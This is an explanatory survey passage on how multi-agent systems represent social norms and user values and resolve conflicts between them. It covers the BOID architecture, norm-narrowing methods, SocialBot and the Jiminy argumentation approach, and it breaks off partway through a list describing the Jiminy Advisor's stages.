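# How software agents reason about social norms and settle conflicts between their users' values

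## Norms, values and the conflicts an agent can face

A multi-agent system consists of several software agents, often acting for different people, that affect one another in a shared environment. The agents may be phone apps, car controllers or programs that arrange the loan of a scientific instrument. Researchers have worked on such systems for more than three decades, and part of that work concerns agents whose actions affect people other than their own users. Designers give these agents an explicit record of the social rules that apply and of what each person cares about, and a procedure for choosing what to do when these conflict.

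In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) describe an app that tells friends and family where its user is. Frank, a student, likes to post his whereabouts, and he has promised to tell his mother, Grace, where he is whenever he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who wants privacy. A public post showing Frank there with his uncle would also reveal Harold's location. The app can please Frank with a public post or protect Harold by telling only Grace, but it cannot fully do both.

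Frank is the app's primary user, the person whose agent it is. Frank, Grace and Harold are all stakeholders, a term for everyone the agent's action affects. A principal is a person an agent acts for. Frank's app has one principal, but an assistant that serves a team has several.

Explicit models of this kind are older than agents that run on large language models, and most of these newer agents do not use them. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) compare the two traditions conceptually, without reporting measurements. They judge that language-model agents do not model norms, institutions or roles, and do not use voting or other methods of group choice. An observer has to infer such an agent's aims from its behaviour. They also concede that a designer has to add all of an older agent's intelligence by hand, so the agent may lack the knowledge to act in some situations.

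### How a program represents a norm

A norm is a standard of expected behaviour in a group. Software represents it as an obligation, permission or prohibition that applies under stated conditions. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh (2012) defines norms precisely for a network of ocean instruments whose owners and users have no authority over one another. He treats every norm as a relation between two parties. The subject is the party the norm applies to, and the object is the party with respect to whom it arises. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the state of affairs it requires, permits or forbids. Singh also includes the organisation within which the norm arises, which Ajmeri and colleagues leave out.

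A commitment is a norm by which one party owes another a stated outcome if a stated condition holds. Frank's promise, written out, has these parts:

- Subject: Frank
- Object: Grace
- Antecedent: Frank is away from home
- Consequent: Frank keeps Grace informed of his location

A prohibition has the same four parts, but the object forbids the subject to bring about the consequent while the antecedent holds. For example, Harold (object) forbids Frank (subject) to publish Harold's location (consequent) when the two are together (antecedent). Singh also defines an authorisation, which permits the subject to bring about the consequent only when the antecedent holds.

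This notation is useful because antecedents and consequents are either true or false, so a program can work out mechanically whether someone has broken a norm. Singh gives the verdict for each combination at the moment when a norm ends:

| Antecedent | Consequent | Commitment | Prohibition | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| false | true | satisfied | no verdict | violated |
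| true | false | violated | satisfied | no verdict |
| true | true | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

Frank violates the commitment if he is away and Grace doesn't hear where he is. If he tells her where he is while he is at home, he satisfies it even though he didn't need to.

Singh assumes that any agent may break a norm, since the participants are independent and nobody can block all their actions in advance, so sanctions are needed. In his model, a sanction is a punishment. For example, the owner of an instrument gives a poor rating to a borrower who tampered with its firmware, or an organisation ejects a member who published shared data. In later work, a sanction can be a reward or a penalty for keeping or breaking a norm, and it can come from others or from the agent itself. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, allow positive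 sanctions as well as negative ones, and they describe an agent that accumulates guilt on its user's behalf when it acts against another person's preferences. A violation does not always lead to a penalty. In one of Singh's scenarios, two laboratories forbid their staff to publish joint results unilaterally, and a researcher who discovers a severe algae bloom goes to the press anyway. The sanctioning process absolves her because she acted to protect public health.

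*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) draws two further distinctions. The first is between descriptive norms, which are how a group behaves, and prescriptive norms, which are how it should behave. Most passengers in a lift face the door, which is a descriptive norm, whereas Harold's prohibition is prescriptive. The second is between regulative norms, which constrain what people do, and constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, like the rules of a game. Singh's instrument network has both. Under a constitutive norm, an administrator's creating an account counts as admitting a new member. A regulative norm forbids the administrator to create accounts without approval. An administrator who ignores this prohibition still admits the member, though the organisation may later revoke the account.

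In practice, the line between descriptive and prescriptive norms can blur. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) simulates the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands a share of 1,000 units and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The simulated proposer works out what it ought to demand from what other players did, taking the norm to be the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted. For example, if responders accepted 500 and rejected 700, the norm is 600.

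### Values, and how they differ from norms

A value is a broad aim that a person considers important, such as privacy, security or pleasure. Designers usually take their lists of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory treats values as motivational goals, among them stimulation, achievement, security and benevolence. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) also mentions two alternatives, Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory and a school of design that asks the people concerned which values matter in their setting instead of taking a list from a theory. Ajmeri and colleagues use only four values for location sharing: pleasure, privacy, recognition and security.

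Most people endorse most of the values on such lists, so a list alone predicts little about what a person will choose. The models therefore record value preferences, a person's ranking or weighting of values in a given context. Murukannaiah and colleagues illustrate the role of context with the example of Charlie, who is visually impaired. When he travels alone, he puts safety above privacy, so his agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. When he travels with Dave, a friend he trusts, the agent has no reason to give up privacy for safety and sends nothing. Ajmeri and colleagues write each preference as a pair of values for a given context. They assume that within one context a person's preferences are never circular, so someone who prefers privacy to safety and safety to pleasure does not also prefer pleasure to privacy. Other models use numerical weights instead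 of a ranking.

These preferences are harder to discover than to write down. Murukannaiah and colleagues doubt that surveys are enough, citing an experiment in which people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas failed to predict what they did in a real one. They would have the agent watch what people do. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that quite different mixtures of values and norms can produce the same behaviour, so observation alone may not reveal which mixture produced it.

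Norms and values both guide action, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe values as abstract ideals that hold across contexts, and norms as concrete rules that depend on context. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) expresses the difference mathematically. A value ranks states of the world by how desirable they are, whereas a norm changes which states people reach. For example, without a tax, a salary of S takes a person's money from M to M + S. Under a norm that imposes a tax at rate t, the same salary takes it to M + S(1 − t). Judging whether that result is better requires a value, and the same tax may score well on one value and badly on another.

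Norms and values also differ in practice, because a person either keeps or breaks a norm but promotes or demotes a value by degrees. A norm of Singh's kind has a second party who can waive it, as Grace can by releasing Frank from his promise. Nobody can waive a value, such as Frank's concern for his privacy.

### Doing more than the norms require

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits others even when it is not the best action for the agent itself. Mashayekhi and colleagues give the example of a junction where one car has the right of way and another must stop. If traffic is heavy in the favoured direction, the stopped car may wait indefinitely even though every driver obeys the rules. A driver who gives way despite having the right of way acts prosocially, rather than merely complying with the rules as the stopped driver does.

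Ajmeri and colleagues call compliance a weak standard because an action may satisfy every applicable norm and still be unfair. The norms themselves may be unfair. *Ethical Decision Making in Multi Agent Systems* notes that agents acting only from self-interest can settle into norms that exploit others. An agent that copies such a norm from its neighbours would still be fully compliant. This is one reason designers give agents a model of other people's interests as well as a list of rules.

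### Three kinds of conflict

Murukannaiah and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict. In one, two norms demand incompatible actions. Suppose Harold had forbidden Frank to tell anyone where the two of them are. Telling Grace would break the prohibition, and silence would break the commitment. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) addresses such conflicts and assumes that the agent must drop one of the norms for good. The aim is to keep a set of compatible norms that includes the most important and relevant ones. This requires some prior view of which norms matter most, in this case whether a mother's claim outranks an uncle's.

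A norm may also conflict with the user's own values. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of someone who works overtime because their coworkers do, although it goes against their own values. Ajmeri and colleagues report a test from earlier research, in which a commitment conflicts with a value when fulfilling it demotes the value, and a prohibition conflicts with a value when the forbidden act would promote the value. By this test, even Frank's promise to his mother is a mild conflict, since keeping it gives him less privacy.

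In the ultimatum game, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues settle conflicts between an agent's values and a norm by taking a weighted average. The agent multiplies the demand based on its values by a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the demand based on the norm by one minus that weight, and adds the two. If the demand based on its values is an even split of 500, the norm is 600 and the weight is 0.75, the agent demands 525. Averaging works here because demands lie on a scale, but there is often no midpoint between keeping a promise and breaking it.

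Finally, one user's values may conflict with another's, even where no norm applies. Frank's taste for pleasure and recognition, for example, conflicts with Harold's wish for privacy. *HM-Req* (2026), a framework for specifying systems that monitor people at work, helps spot such conflicts early by scoring how far apart two stakeholders' values lie on Schwartz's two-dimensional map of 56 values. For one sample requirement, the values of a shop-floor worker and a manager score 0.55, in the top quarter of possible scores, while those of the manager and the product owner score about 0.27. A high score means that the values are far apart and the requirement deserves a closer look, but it doesn't determine who should yield.

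### Turning several people's preferences into one choice

Often no option satisfies everyone, so the agent needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one choice. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) notes that satisfying everyone gets harder as the range of relevant values grows. Even with better forecasting, the agent still needs an aggregation rule. Sifakis (2026) observes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a model of the world can predict an action's results but cannot resolve a conflict between values.

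Suppose that utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person, takes these fictitious values:

| Option | Frank | Harold | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post publicly | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Tell only Grace | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest total utility, which is the public post, by 10 to 8. Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person does best, which is the private message, because nobody has a utility below 4 under it, while Harold has 1 under the public post.

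Majority voting gives each person one vote and picks the option with the most votes. Frank's and Harold's votes cancel out. If a cousin, Ida, joins them and gets 4 from the public post and 5 from the private message, the private message wins by two votes to one, even though the public post has the larger total, 14 against 13. Voting ignores how strongly people prefer an option, so Harold gets his preferred outcome here but would lose if Ida slightly preferred the public post. Ajmeri and colleagues describe their majority-voting baseline as corresponding to utility maximisation. Ida's case shows that the two can choose different options when some people have far more at stake than others. With three or more options, voting is also subject to paradoxes and gives people reasons to misreport their preferences.

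Maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) traces it to his 1958 work. Ajmeri and colleagues describe the objection to utilitarianism that motivates it, which is that increasing total utility can mean treating a few people unfairly. Rawls's theory concerns the design of a just society, and it was the agent designers who extended it to choices as small as a single post on a phone. One may accept maximin for institutions but doubt that it suits every small choice.

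Maximin also differs from equality, though the two often appear together in this literature. Murukannaiah and colleagues define an egalitarian stance as one that minimises disparity between people. Offered (5, 9) or (4, 4), a maximin agent takes (5, 9), while an agent that minimises disparity takes (4, 4), which leaves both people worse off. An awkward consequence of maximin is that an agent following it would choose (4, 4) over (100, 3.9), because no gain to Frank, however large, can make up for even a small loss to Harold once Harold is the worst off.

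These calculations assume that one person's utilities are comparable with another's. Multiplying Harold's utilities by ten doesn't change his preference for the private message, but it reverses both results. The public post now yields (9, 10) and the private message (4, 40), so the private message has the higher total, 44 against 19, while maximin favours the public post, where the worst-off person has 9 instead of 4.

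Adding ten to Harold's original numbers instead gives (9, 11) and (4, 14). The utilitarian rule still selects the public post, 20 to 18, but maximin switches to it. The utilitarian rule requires a gain of one unit to be worth the same to both people. Maximin requires levels to be comparable, so that Frank at 4 is as well off as Harold at 4. Majority voting requires neither, because neither change affects how anyone votes.

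Designers mostly assume that different people's preferences can be compared. Ajmeri and colleagues have people rate options on a fixed scale. Barez and Torr confine every preference to the range from −1 to 1 and average across people. A common scale makes it possible to combine ratings, but it cannot show that Frank's top rating and Harold's express equal concern. Barez and Torr warn that the choice between utilitarian and egalitarian aggregation can change the result profoundly, and they have not tested their formalism on data. People must also first agree roughly on what each value means before their value preferences can be compared, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If Frank takes "privacy" to mean keeping strangers away and Harold takes it to mean keeping the family out as well, they want different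 things even when they give privacy equal weight.

### Learning from rewards

Some agents learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the behaviour that brings the most reward over time. Mashayekhi and colleagues use a simple version. After each action, the agent updates its estimate U of what the action is worth by the rule U_new = (1 − α) × U_old + α × r, where r is the reward and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest experience counts. With α at 0.1, an estimate of 5 and a reward of 10 give a new estimate of 5.5. Early on, the agent often acts at random to find out what its options yield, and later it mostly repeats what has worked. The reward determines whose interests the agent learns to serve. If it reflects only the user's gains, the agent has no reason to give way to anyone else unless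 doing so benefits the user. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the reward a separate component for each value and add the components up with weights that express a person's value preferences. They also try to recover the weights from observed behaviour, but the result is again ambiguous because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

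## BOID: an agent whose obligations conflict with its desires

An agent with an explicit record of its obligations still needs a way to decide when to follow them. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) proposes ranking the agent's motives in a fixed order. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. It extends BDI, an older family of designs that had no separate place for obligations. It is meant for an agent that has more goals than it can pursue, so the agent's main problem is choosing which desires and obligations to follow.

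### Four sets of rules

Beliefs describe how the agent expects the world to be. Obligations are motives that come from outside, such as norms and commitments to other people, while desires come from the agent itself. Intentions result from its earlier decisions and give its behaviour some stability.

Each component is a set of if-then rules. "If I go to the conference, I should not spend too much" is an obligation rule. Some rules, such as a desire for a good hotel, have no condition and always apply. The agent also has observations, which no rule can override.

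Broersen and colleagues list fifteen types of conflict, four within individual components and eleven between components. Two obligations conflict, for example, when a person must be both honest and polite but the honest answer is rude. An obligation conflicts with a desire when someone wants to smoke in a non-smoking office. Some conflicts involve three components, any two of which would be compatible without the third. For example, a person may intend to go to a conference, want cheap travel and know that travel to this conference is expensive.

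### How the agent reaches a decision

Every rule has a number, and lower numbers go first. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a set containing only its observations.
2. It looks for unused rules whose condition is already in the set and whose conclusion does not contradict the set.
3. It takes the rule with the lowest number and adds its conclusion to the set.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no rule qualifies.

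A planning component turns the finished set, called an extension, into actions. In BOID, a high-ranking obligation takes priority over a conflicting desire by entering the set earlier. The agent later skips the desire, without deleting it, because it contradicts something already there.

Belief rules have the lowest numbers, so the agent returns to them each time it adds an obligation, intention or desire. This lets it work out the consequences of one motive before it considers the next.

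### A conference trip, worked twice

In the paper's main example, an agent intends to go to a conference and must not spend too much on the trip. It can afford a cheap flight with a better hotel or an expensive flight with a cheap hotel. It wants the better hotel, but a secretary has already booked the expensive flight.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Belief 1 | (always) | the flight is expensive |
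| Belief 2 | spending stays within the limit | cheap flight and better hotel |
| Belief 3 | spending stays within the limit | expensive flight and cheap hotel |
| Belief 4 | expensive flight and better hotel | spending exceeds the limit |
| Intention | (always) | attend the conference |
| Obligation | attend the conference | spending stays within the limit |
| Desire | (always) | better hotel |

These rules differ from the paper's in two places. The paper swaps the hotels in beliefs 2 and 3, which contradicts its own description and result, and omits belief 4, which the second run below needs.

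Suppose first that the agent ranks obligations above desires, in the order beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires (BIOD). Belief 1 adds the expensive flight to the set, the intention adds attending the conference, and the obligation adds that spending stays within the limit. The agent then returns to its beliefs. Belief 2 contradicts the expensive flight, so only belief 3 applies, and it adds the cheap hotel. When the agent reaches its desire for a better hotel, the set already contains the opposite, so the agent goes to the conference and stays in the cheap hotel.

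If desires outrank obligations (BIDO), the expensive flight and the conference enter the set as before, but the better hotel comes next. The agent then applies belief 4 and adds that spending exceeds the limit. The obligation contradicts this, so the agent skips the obligation and overspends.

Without belief 4, nothing in the set would contradict the obligation. The agent would book the expensive flight and the better hotel and still conclude that it was within its limit. The ranking would not prevent this, because it can only settle conflicts that the agent's beliefs reveal.

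### Orderings as agent types

There are 24 ways to rank four components. Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first, because the others allow wishful thinking. In one of their examples, someone wants a long holiday but cannot get time off work. An agent that ranks desires above beliefs concludes that it is going on holiday, even though it believes it has no time off.

The remaining six orders define types of agent. A social agent ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish one does the reverse. A stable agent ranks its intentions above both, and an open-minded agent ranks them below both.

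| Order | Obligations against desires | Place of intentions |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | social | above both (stable) |
| BIDO | selfish | above both (stable) |
| BOID | social | between them |
| BDIO | selfish | between them |
| BODI | social | below both (open-minded) |
| BDOI | selfish | below both (open-minded) |

An agent labelled "social" does not always put its obligations first. If a social but stable agent has planned an evening at the cinema and then finds that it ought to visit its mother, it still goes to the cinema unless it reconsiders its plan. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) also links an agent's type to the way it resolves conflicts.

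A designer may also leave part of the ranking open, so the agent can arrive at several extensions and has to choose one. Broersen and colleagues use an example to explain why it should complete each extension before choosing. Al owes Bob one task and Chris another, and he cannot do both. A further norm requires him to warn Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to warn him could damage Al's reputation. Al would miss this risk if he compared only the two tasks. The researchers list several ways to choose between finished extensions, including picking one at random, but find drawbacks in all of them and leave the question to later research.

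Their evidence is a prototype in the programming language Prolog, which they used to check that the agent types behave as expected on examples like these. They report no simulation or user study.

### When one norm conflicts with another

Ranking obligations above desires does not help when honesty conflicts with politeness, since both are obligations. BOID can give each obligation its own priority number, but the paper offers no principle for assigning the numbers. One version of the prototype tries rules in the order they appear in the program.

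Lawyers have older principles for resolving conflicts between norms. A norm from a higher authority beats one from a lower authority (*lex superior*), a later norm beats an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a specific norm beats a general one (*lex specialis*). These principles can conflict. Suppose a hospital director forbids staff to share patient records, and a ward nurse later permits one family to see one chart. The director's rule prevails under the first principle, but the nurse's permission prevails under the other two.

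In *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008) keep the losing norm but narrow its scope, so that it still applies wherever the two norms do not conflict. Their program reports a conflict between a prohibition and an obligation or permission when both norms can apply to the same agent, role and action, their periods in force overlap, and some values of the action's variables satisfy the limits in both.

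In their example, one norm obliges an agent to place a sensor on a grid at a position with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 5 to 45. Another forbids placing it where X is from 5 to 60 and Y from 15 to 40. The two overlap where X is from 10 to 50 and Y from 15 to 40. If the obligation has priority, the program takes each of its limits in turn, reverses it and adds it to a copy of the prohibition:

- X below 10 leaves a strip with X from 5 up to 10.
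- X above 50 leaves a strip with X from just over 50 to 60.
- Y below 5 and Y above 45 leave nothing, because the prohibition never covered those positions.

Two narrower prohibitions replace the original, and the obligation stays the same. Narrowing can still remove most of a norm. The original prohibition covered 56 whole-number values of X, and the two replacements together cover 15.

The test for conflict also flags norms that the agent could satisfy together. Under the paper's definition of compliance, an agent fulfils an obligation by performing a single action within the obligation's scope. The agent could therefore place the sensor at X = 20, Y = 10 and break neither norm, but the program would still cut back the prohibition.

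Designers decide which norm yields by writing policies. Vasconcelos and colleagues formalise two of the legal principles as policies. The recency policy compares when the norms were issued, and the authority policy compares the ranks of their issuers. If no policy covers a case, the newly added norm yields.

They also describe a rescue in which a commander must evacuate stranded aid workers. His team is forbidden to fly helicopters in bad weather or share its drone intelligence, and the weather turns bad. The obligation to evacuate does not mention flying, but the program has a rule that evacuation includes a helicopter flight, so it detects the indirect conflict. It can narrow the flying ban to allow this one flight. Alternatively, the commander can ask a partner team with its own helicopters for help, and the program can narrow the sharing ban to let one contact receive information about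 one area. The program works out both exceptions, but the commander still has to judge whether flying in a storm is worse than sharing intelligence.

Repeated narrowing can require a lot of computation. If a new norm conflicts with n existing norms, each with c limits, and is narrowed to avoid conflict with all of them, it can split into as many as c^n pieces, or 59,049 for ten norms with three limits each. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely in practice.

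### Asking what the user values

Authority, recency and specificity are properties of the norms and don't depend on what the user cares about. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) uses the user's values instead. Suppose a father has agreed to let the grandparents see where his daughter is, and also to keep her location private during school trips. If he values safety more than privacy, his values favour sharing her location during a school trip, whichever agreement he made first.

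*Automatic conflict resolution of social commitments using value-based models* (Kayal, 2017) describes the source of the data, an online user study with simulated tasks. Participants created agreements about sharing locations, supplied profiles of their values, and stated how they would want conflicts between the agreements resolved. Researchers can therefore compare a resolution based on someone's values with the one that person asked for. Neither BOID nor the narrowing method has been checked this way. The check is limited because people may choose differently when a real child or friendship is involved. The approach also requires each user to provide a value profile.

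### Who chooses the ranking?

The main advantage of a fixed ranking is that anyone can inspect it. From the order of the letters in BIOD, a reader can predict that the agent will put its obligations above its desires. But Broersen and colleagues leave the choice of order to the engineer who builds the agent, and users may not agree with that choice. An employer might well want a social agent where the employee using it would prefer a selfish one.

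The ranking also ignores how much each obligation or desire matters. In a fully ranked BOID agent, either every obligation precedes every desire or every desire precedes every obligation, so a social agent, which puts obligations first, will sacrifice something its user cares about deeply to meet a trivial obligation. Broersen and colleagues suggest attaching gains and losses to individual rules but do not develop the idea. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) gives each norm a strength, which can range from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription.

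Malle and colleagues also tested how far norms depend on the setting. They showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a beach and asked what one is supposed to do there, or not allowed to do. They then took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one place, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. This suggests that a designer cannot write one list of norms for every setting. The figures probably exaggerate the differences, though, because people type only what comes to mind. Another 100 people who saw prescriptions taken from other places rejected them only about half the time.

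*Ethical guideline for the use of AI and value conflict challenges* defends a more basic objection, that some conflicts between values have no correct ranking. It concedes that ranking handles such conflicts better in theory, but denies that it does so in real decisions.

One reply is that an agent without an explicit ranking may still favour some norms over others, but less visibly. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that designers cannot easily tell which norm an agent favours in a conflict if it learns from rewards and penalties. He also concedes that explicit rules work poorly in large, uncertain environments. The difficulty of telling which norm an agent favours is a good reason to keep rankings visible, but it does not show that any particular ranking is right.

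Other replies change who chooses. Kayal and colleagues take the priorities from the user, and Malle and colleagues start from norms that members of a community report, then refine them through feedback. The agent could also let several stakeholders argue over which norm applies. In *BOID\**, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) want the agent to make explicit its reasons for adopting a goal and prioritizing it. Users could then dispute those reasons, but they would still need the power to change the result.

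### Planning when the norms change

People add exceptions and change their minds, so an agent's norms may be out of date by the time it acts. The narrowing method can handle this, but to remove a norm, the program has to return to the state before that norm arrived and add all the later ones again.

In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), the agent leaves every stated norm unchanged and works out which ones prevail each time it is about to act. The program, SocialBot, answers questions about what other users like. Before it reveals a person's preferences, it checks whether that person has given permission, and it assumes a refusal if they have said nothing.

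A permission fails in either of two cases:

- The person later states a prohibition that covers everything the permission covers.
- The person states, earlier or later, a prohibition that covers the act in question but only part of what was permitted.

If Karli first forbids the agent to share her medical records and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the permission is an exception to the ban, and the agent may tell him. If she instead first asks the agent to share her health conditions with her children and later forbids it to share her medical records, the ban cancels the request, even though the request was more specific.

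If she instead forbids the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions and later allows it to share her records, the narrow ban survives. So a ban beats a permission whether it is the later, broader rule or the earlier, narrower one, and the agent stays silent in both cases. This is a sensible bias for private information, but the agent may misread Karli, who could have assumed that her children would still hear about her health. Olson and colleagues accept that inferring a person's beliefs from their statements gives an estimate.

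They proved that these rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible in the same context, and tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues. In one, Plato likes juice and soda. He forbids sharing his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then allows sharing his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is a refusal, because the ban and the permission overlap and neither contains the other. SocialBot answered correctly in every dialogue. But the researchers wrote the dialogues and labelled the correct answers themselves, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program interprets the sentences correctly and applies the rules as intended. It doesn't show whether people would agree with the answers, and the researchers are still collecting conversations with real users.

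They tested only one action, sharing a preference. The planner also treats an obligation as only a permission, so "You must tell my children" allows SocialBot to answer the children's questions but never prompts it to contact them. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) instead addresses planning under conflicting norms when actions have uncertain results, and demonstrates its method in a simulated vacuum-cleaning task.

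SocialBot also applies only one person's norms to each decision. If Karli's husband believes he has a right to know about her illness and she has not agreed to disclose it, the program cannot weigh his claim against hers.

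## Jiminy: letting stakeholders' norms argue it out

Many devices affect several parties, each with its own norms. Suppose a smart home's sensors detect marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, and possessing marijuana is illegal where the family lives. The system could take no action, alert only the parents, or alert the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system would each handle this differently.

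*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) uses this case to introduce Jiminy, an architecture named after Pinocchio's conscience. Each stakeholder supplies norms to Jiminy, whereas a fixed ranking like BOID's orders one agent's own motives. Stakeholders such as companies and courts can't join the discussion every time a device has to act, so a program called an avatar represents each of them. The system builds arguments from the norms and uses a formal procedure to determine which arguments to accept.

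The researchers reject both a majority vote and a rule that the law always comes first. Alcaraz also argues against voting because, if the parties judged separately, one might have a highly relevant argument that would have changed the others' minds but no way to share it.

### Arguments, attacks and accepted sets

Jiminy relies on abstract argumentation, a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. An argument is a conclusion together with the reasons for it. The theory ignores what the arguments contain and records only which ones attack which, where an attack means that accepting one argument is a reason to reject the other. Three arguments from the smart home show how this works:

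- B: the police should be told, because a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law.
- D: smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behaviour.
- E: the sensors show that the teenager is smoking for recreation.

E attacks D, and D attacks B. Nothing attacks E, so E is accepted and D is rejected. D was B's only attacker, so B is accepted too, and the accepted set is {B, E}.

In Dung's terms, E defends B by attacking D, which attacks B. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set defends all its members. {B} is not admissible, since D attacks B and B does not attack D. {E} is admissible but leaves out B, which it defends. An admissible set that includes everything it defends is a complete extension. The smallest complete extension is called grounded, and a complete extension that cannot be enlarged is called preferred.

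In this example, {B, E} is both the grounded extension and a preferred extension. The two differ if X and Y are the only arguments and each attacks the other. The grounded extension is then empty, which leaves the dispute unresolved, while {X} and {Y} are both preferred extensions. Each preferred extension is a position that someone could consistently defend.

### What the house should do

The full example has eight norms, each linked to one or more values:

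| Stakeholder | Norm | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly | health |
| Family | If a child behaves badly, alert the parents | responsibility |
| Family | If the parents have been alerted, do not alert the police | autonomy |
| Manufacturer | Do good to consumers | consumers' good |
| Manufacturer | Obey the law | legality |
| Manufacturer | To do good to consumers, do not report them to the police unless the law requires it | privacy |
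| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally | health, legality |
| Law | If there is illegal behaviour, alert the police | legality |

The teenager contributes D, the claim about medical use. The family's norms produce argument A, that the house should not involve the police because it has alerted the parents. The manufacturer's norms produce argument C, that the house should not involve the police, to protect customers' privacy.

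Without A and C, the arguments would settle the matter as before, and the house would alert the police. But A and B attack each other, as do B and C, which leaves two preferred extensions. Under {B, E} the house alerts the police, and under {A, C, E} it tells only the parents. The grounded extension contains only E, which does not determine whether the house should alert the police.

Liao and colleagues choose between the two by ranking values from most to least important: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, consumers' good and health. Under the "democratic" principle, one of their two ways of comparing sets of values, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other, it contains one that ranks at least as high. {B, E} promotes legality, the top value, so the house alerts the police. If responsibility ranked above legality, the house would tell only the parents.

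Under the "elitist" principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if the second contains a value that no value in the first ranks below. Both sets here include health, the lowest-ranked value, so they tie. Whether the police hear about the teenager therefore depends on both the ranking and the principle the designer chooses for comparing sets. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given. They expect certification authorities to supply one when a system comes to market, though users of less critical systems might set their own.

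### Two audiences, the same arguments

Value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced and later developed with Katie Atkinson, applies values earlier, to the attacks between arguments. Each argument promotes a value. An audience is a person or group with a particular ranking of values. An attack fails for an audience that ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The audience then uses only the successful attacks to work out which arguments stand.

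Suppose everyone accepts that the teenager smokes for recreation, and that A promotes autonomy, B legality and C privacy. Consider two imaginary audiences:

| Audience | Ranking | Attacks that succeed | Accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors | legality, privacy, autonomy | B on A, B on C | B | alert the police |
| Parents | autonomy, legality, privacy | A on B, B on C | A, C | alert only the parents |

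No argument defeats B for the prosecutors, but A defeats it for the parents. The parents rank privacy below legality, so B would defeat the manufacturer's argument C if A were absent. C stands because A defeats B. The house alerts the police only if the audience ranks legality above both autonomy and privacy.

The method shows that the audiences disagree because they rank autonomy and legality differently, even though they accept the same facts and consider the same arguments. A ranking does not capture disagreements about how well an option serves a value.

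*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) models both sources of disagreement. Each agent sets a minimum score for each value and accepts a proposition only if it reaches every minimum. With minimums of 1 and 2 for two values, say privacy and law enforcement, an agent rejects a proposition that scores 2 and 1 but accepts one that scores 1 and 3. Two agents with identical minimums may still disagree because they score the proposition differently. For example, parents could share the prosecutors' ranking and still doubt that a police visit would promote legality much.

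### When pooling the arguments is not enough

In the journal version, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drop the ranking of values because stakeholders may never agree on one. Their system looks for a resolution in four stages instead. The example is a smart speaker that records conversations at home and picks up signs of a threat to many lives. The stakeholders supply these norms:

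- Law: the manufacturer's devices should comply with the law. Companies doing business in Norway should comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation.
- Household: devices that collect data should protect their users' privacy. They should also report grave dangers to the authorities.
- Manufacturer: a device that detects a possible grave danger should collect data without the users' explicit permission. Registration in Norway counts as doing business there.

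The stakeholders also share a list of which obligations conflict, and some conflicts run in one direction only. Protecting privacy attacks reporting a danger, for example, but reporting does not attack privacy. The stages then run as follows:

1. Jiminy considers each stakeholder separately. The household's privacy norm defeats its own reporting norm, so the household wants privacy. The law wants compliance and the manufacturer wants to collect data. Each of these conflicts with the other two.
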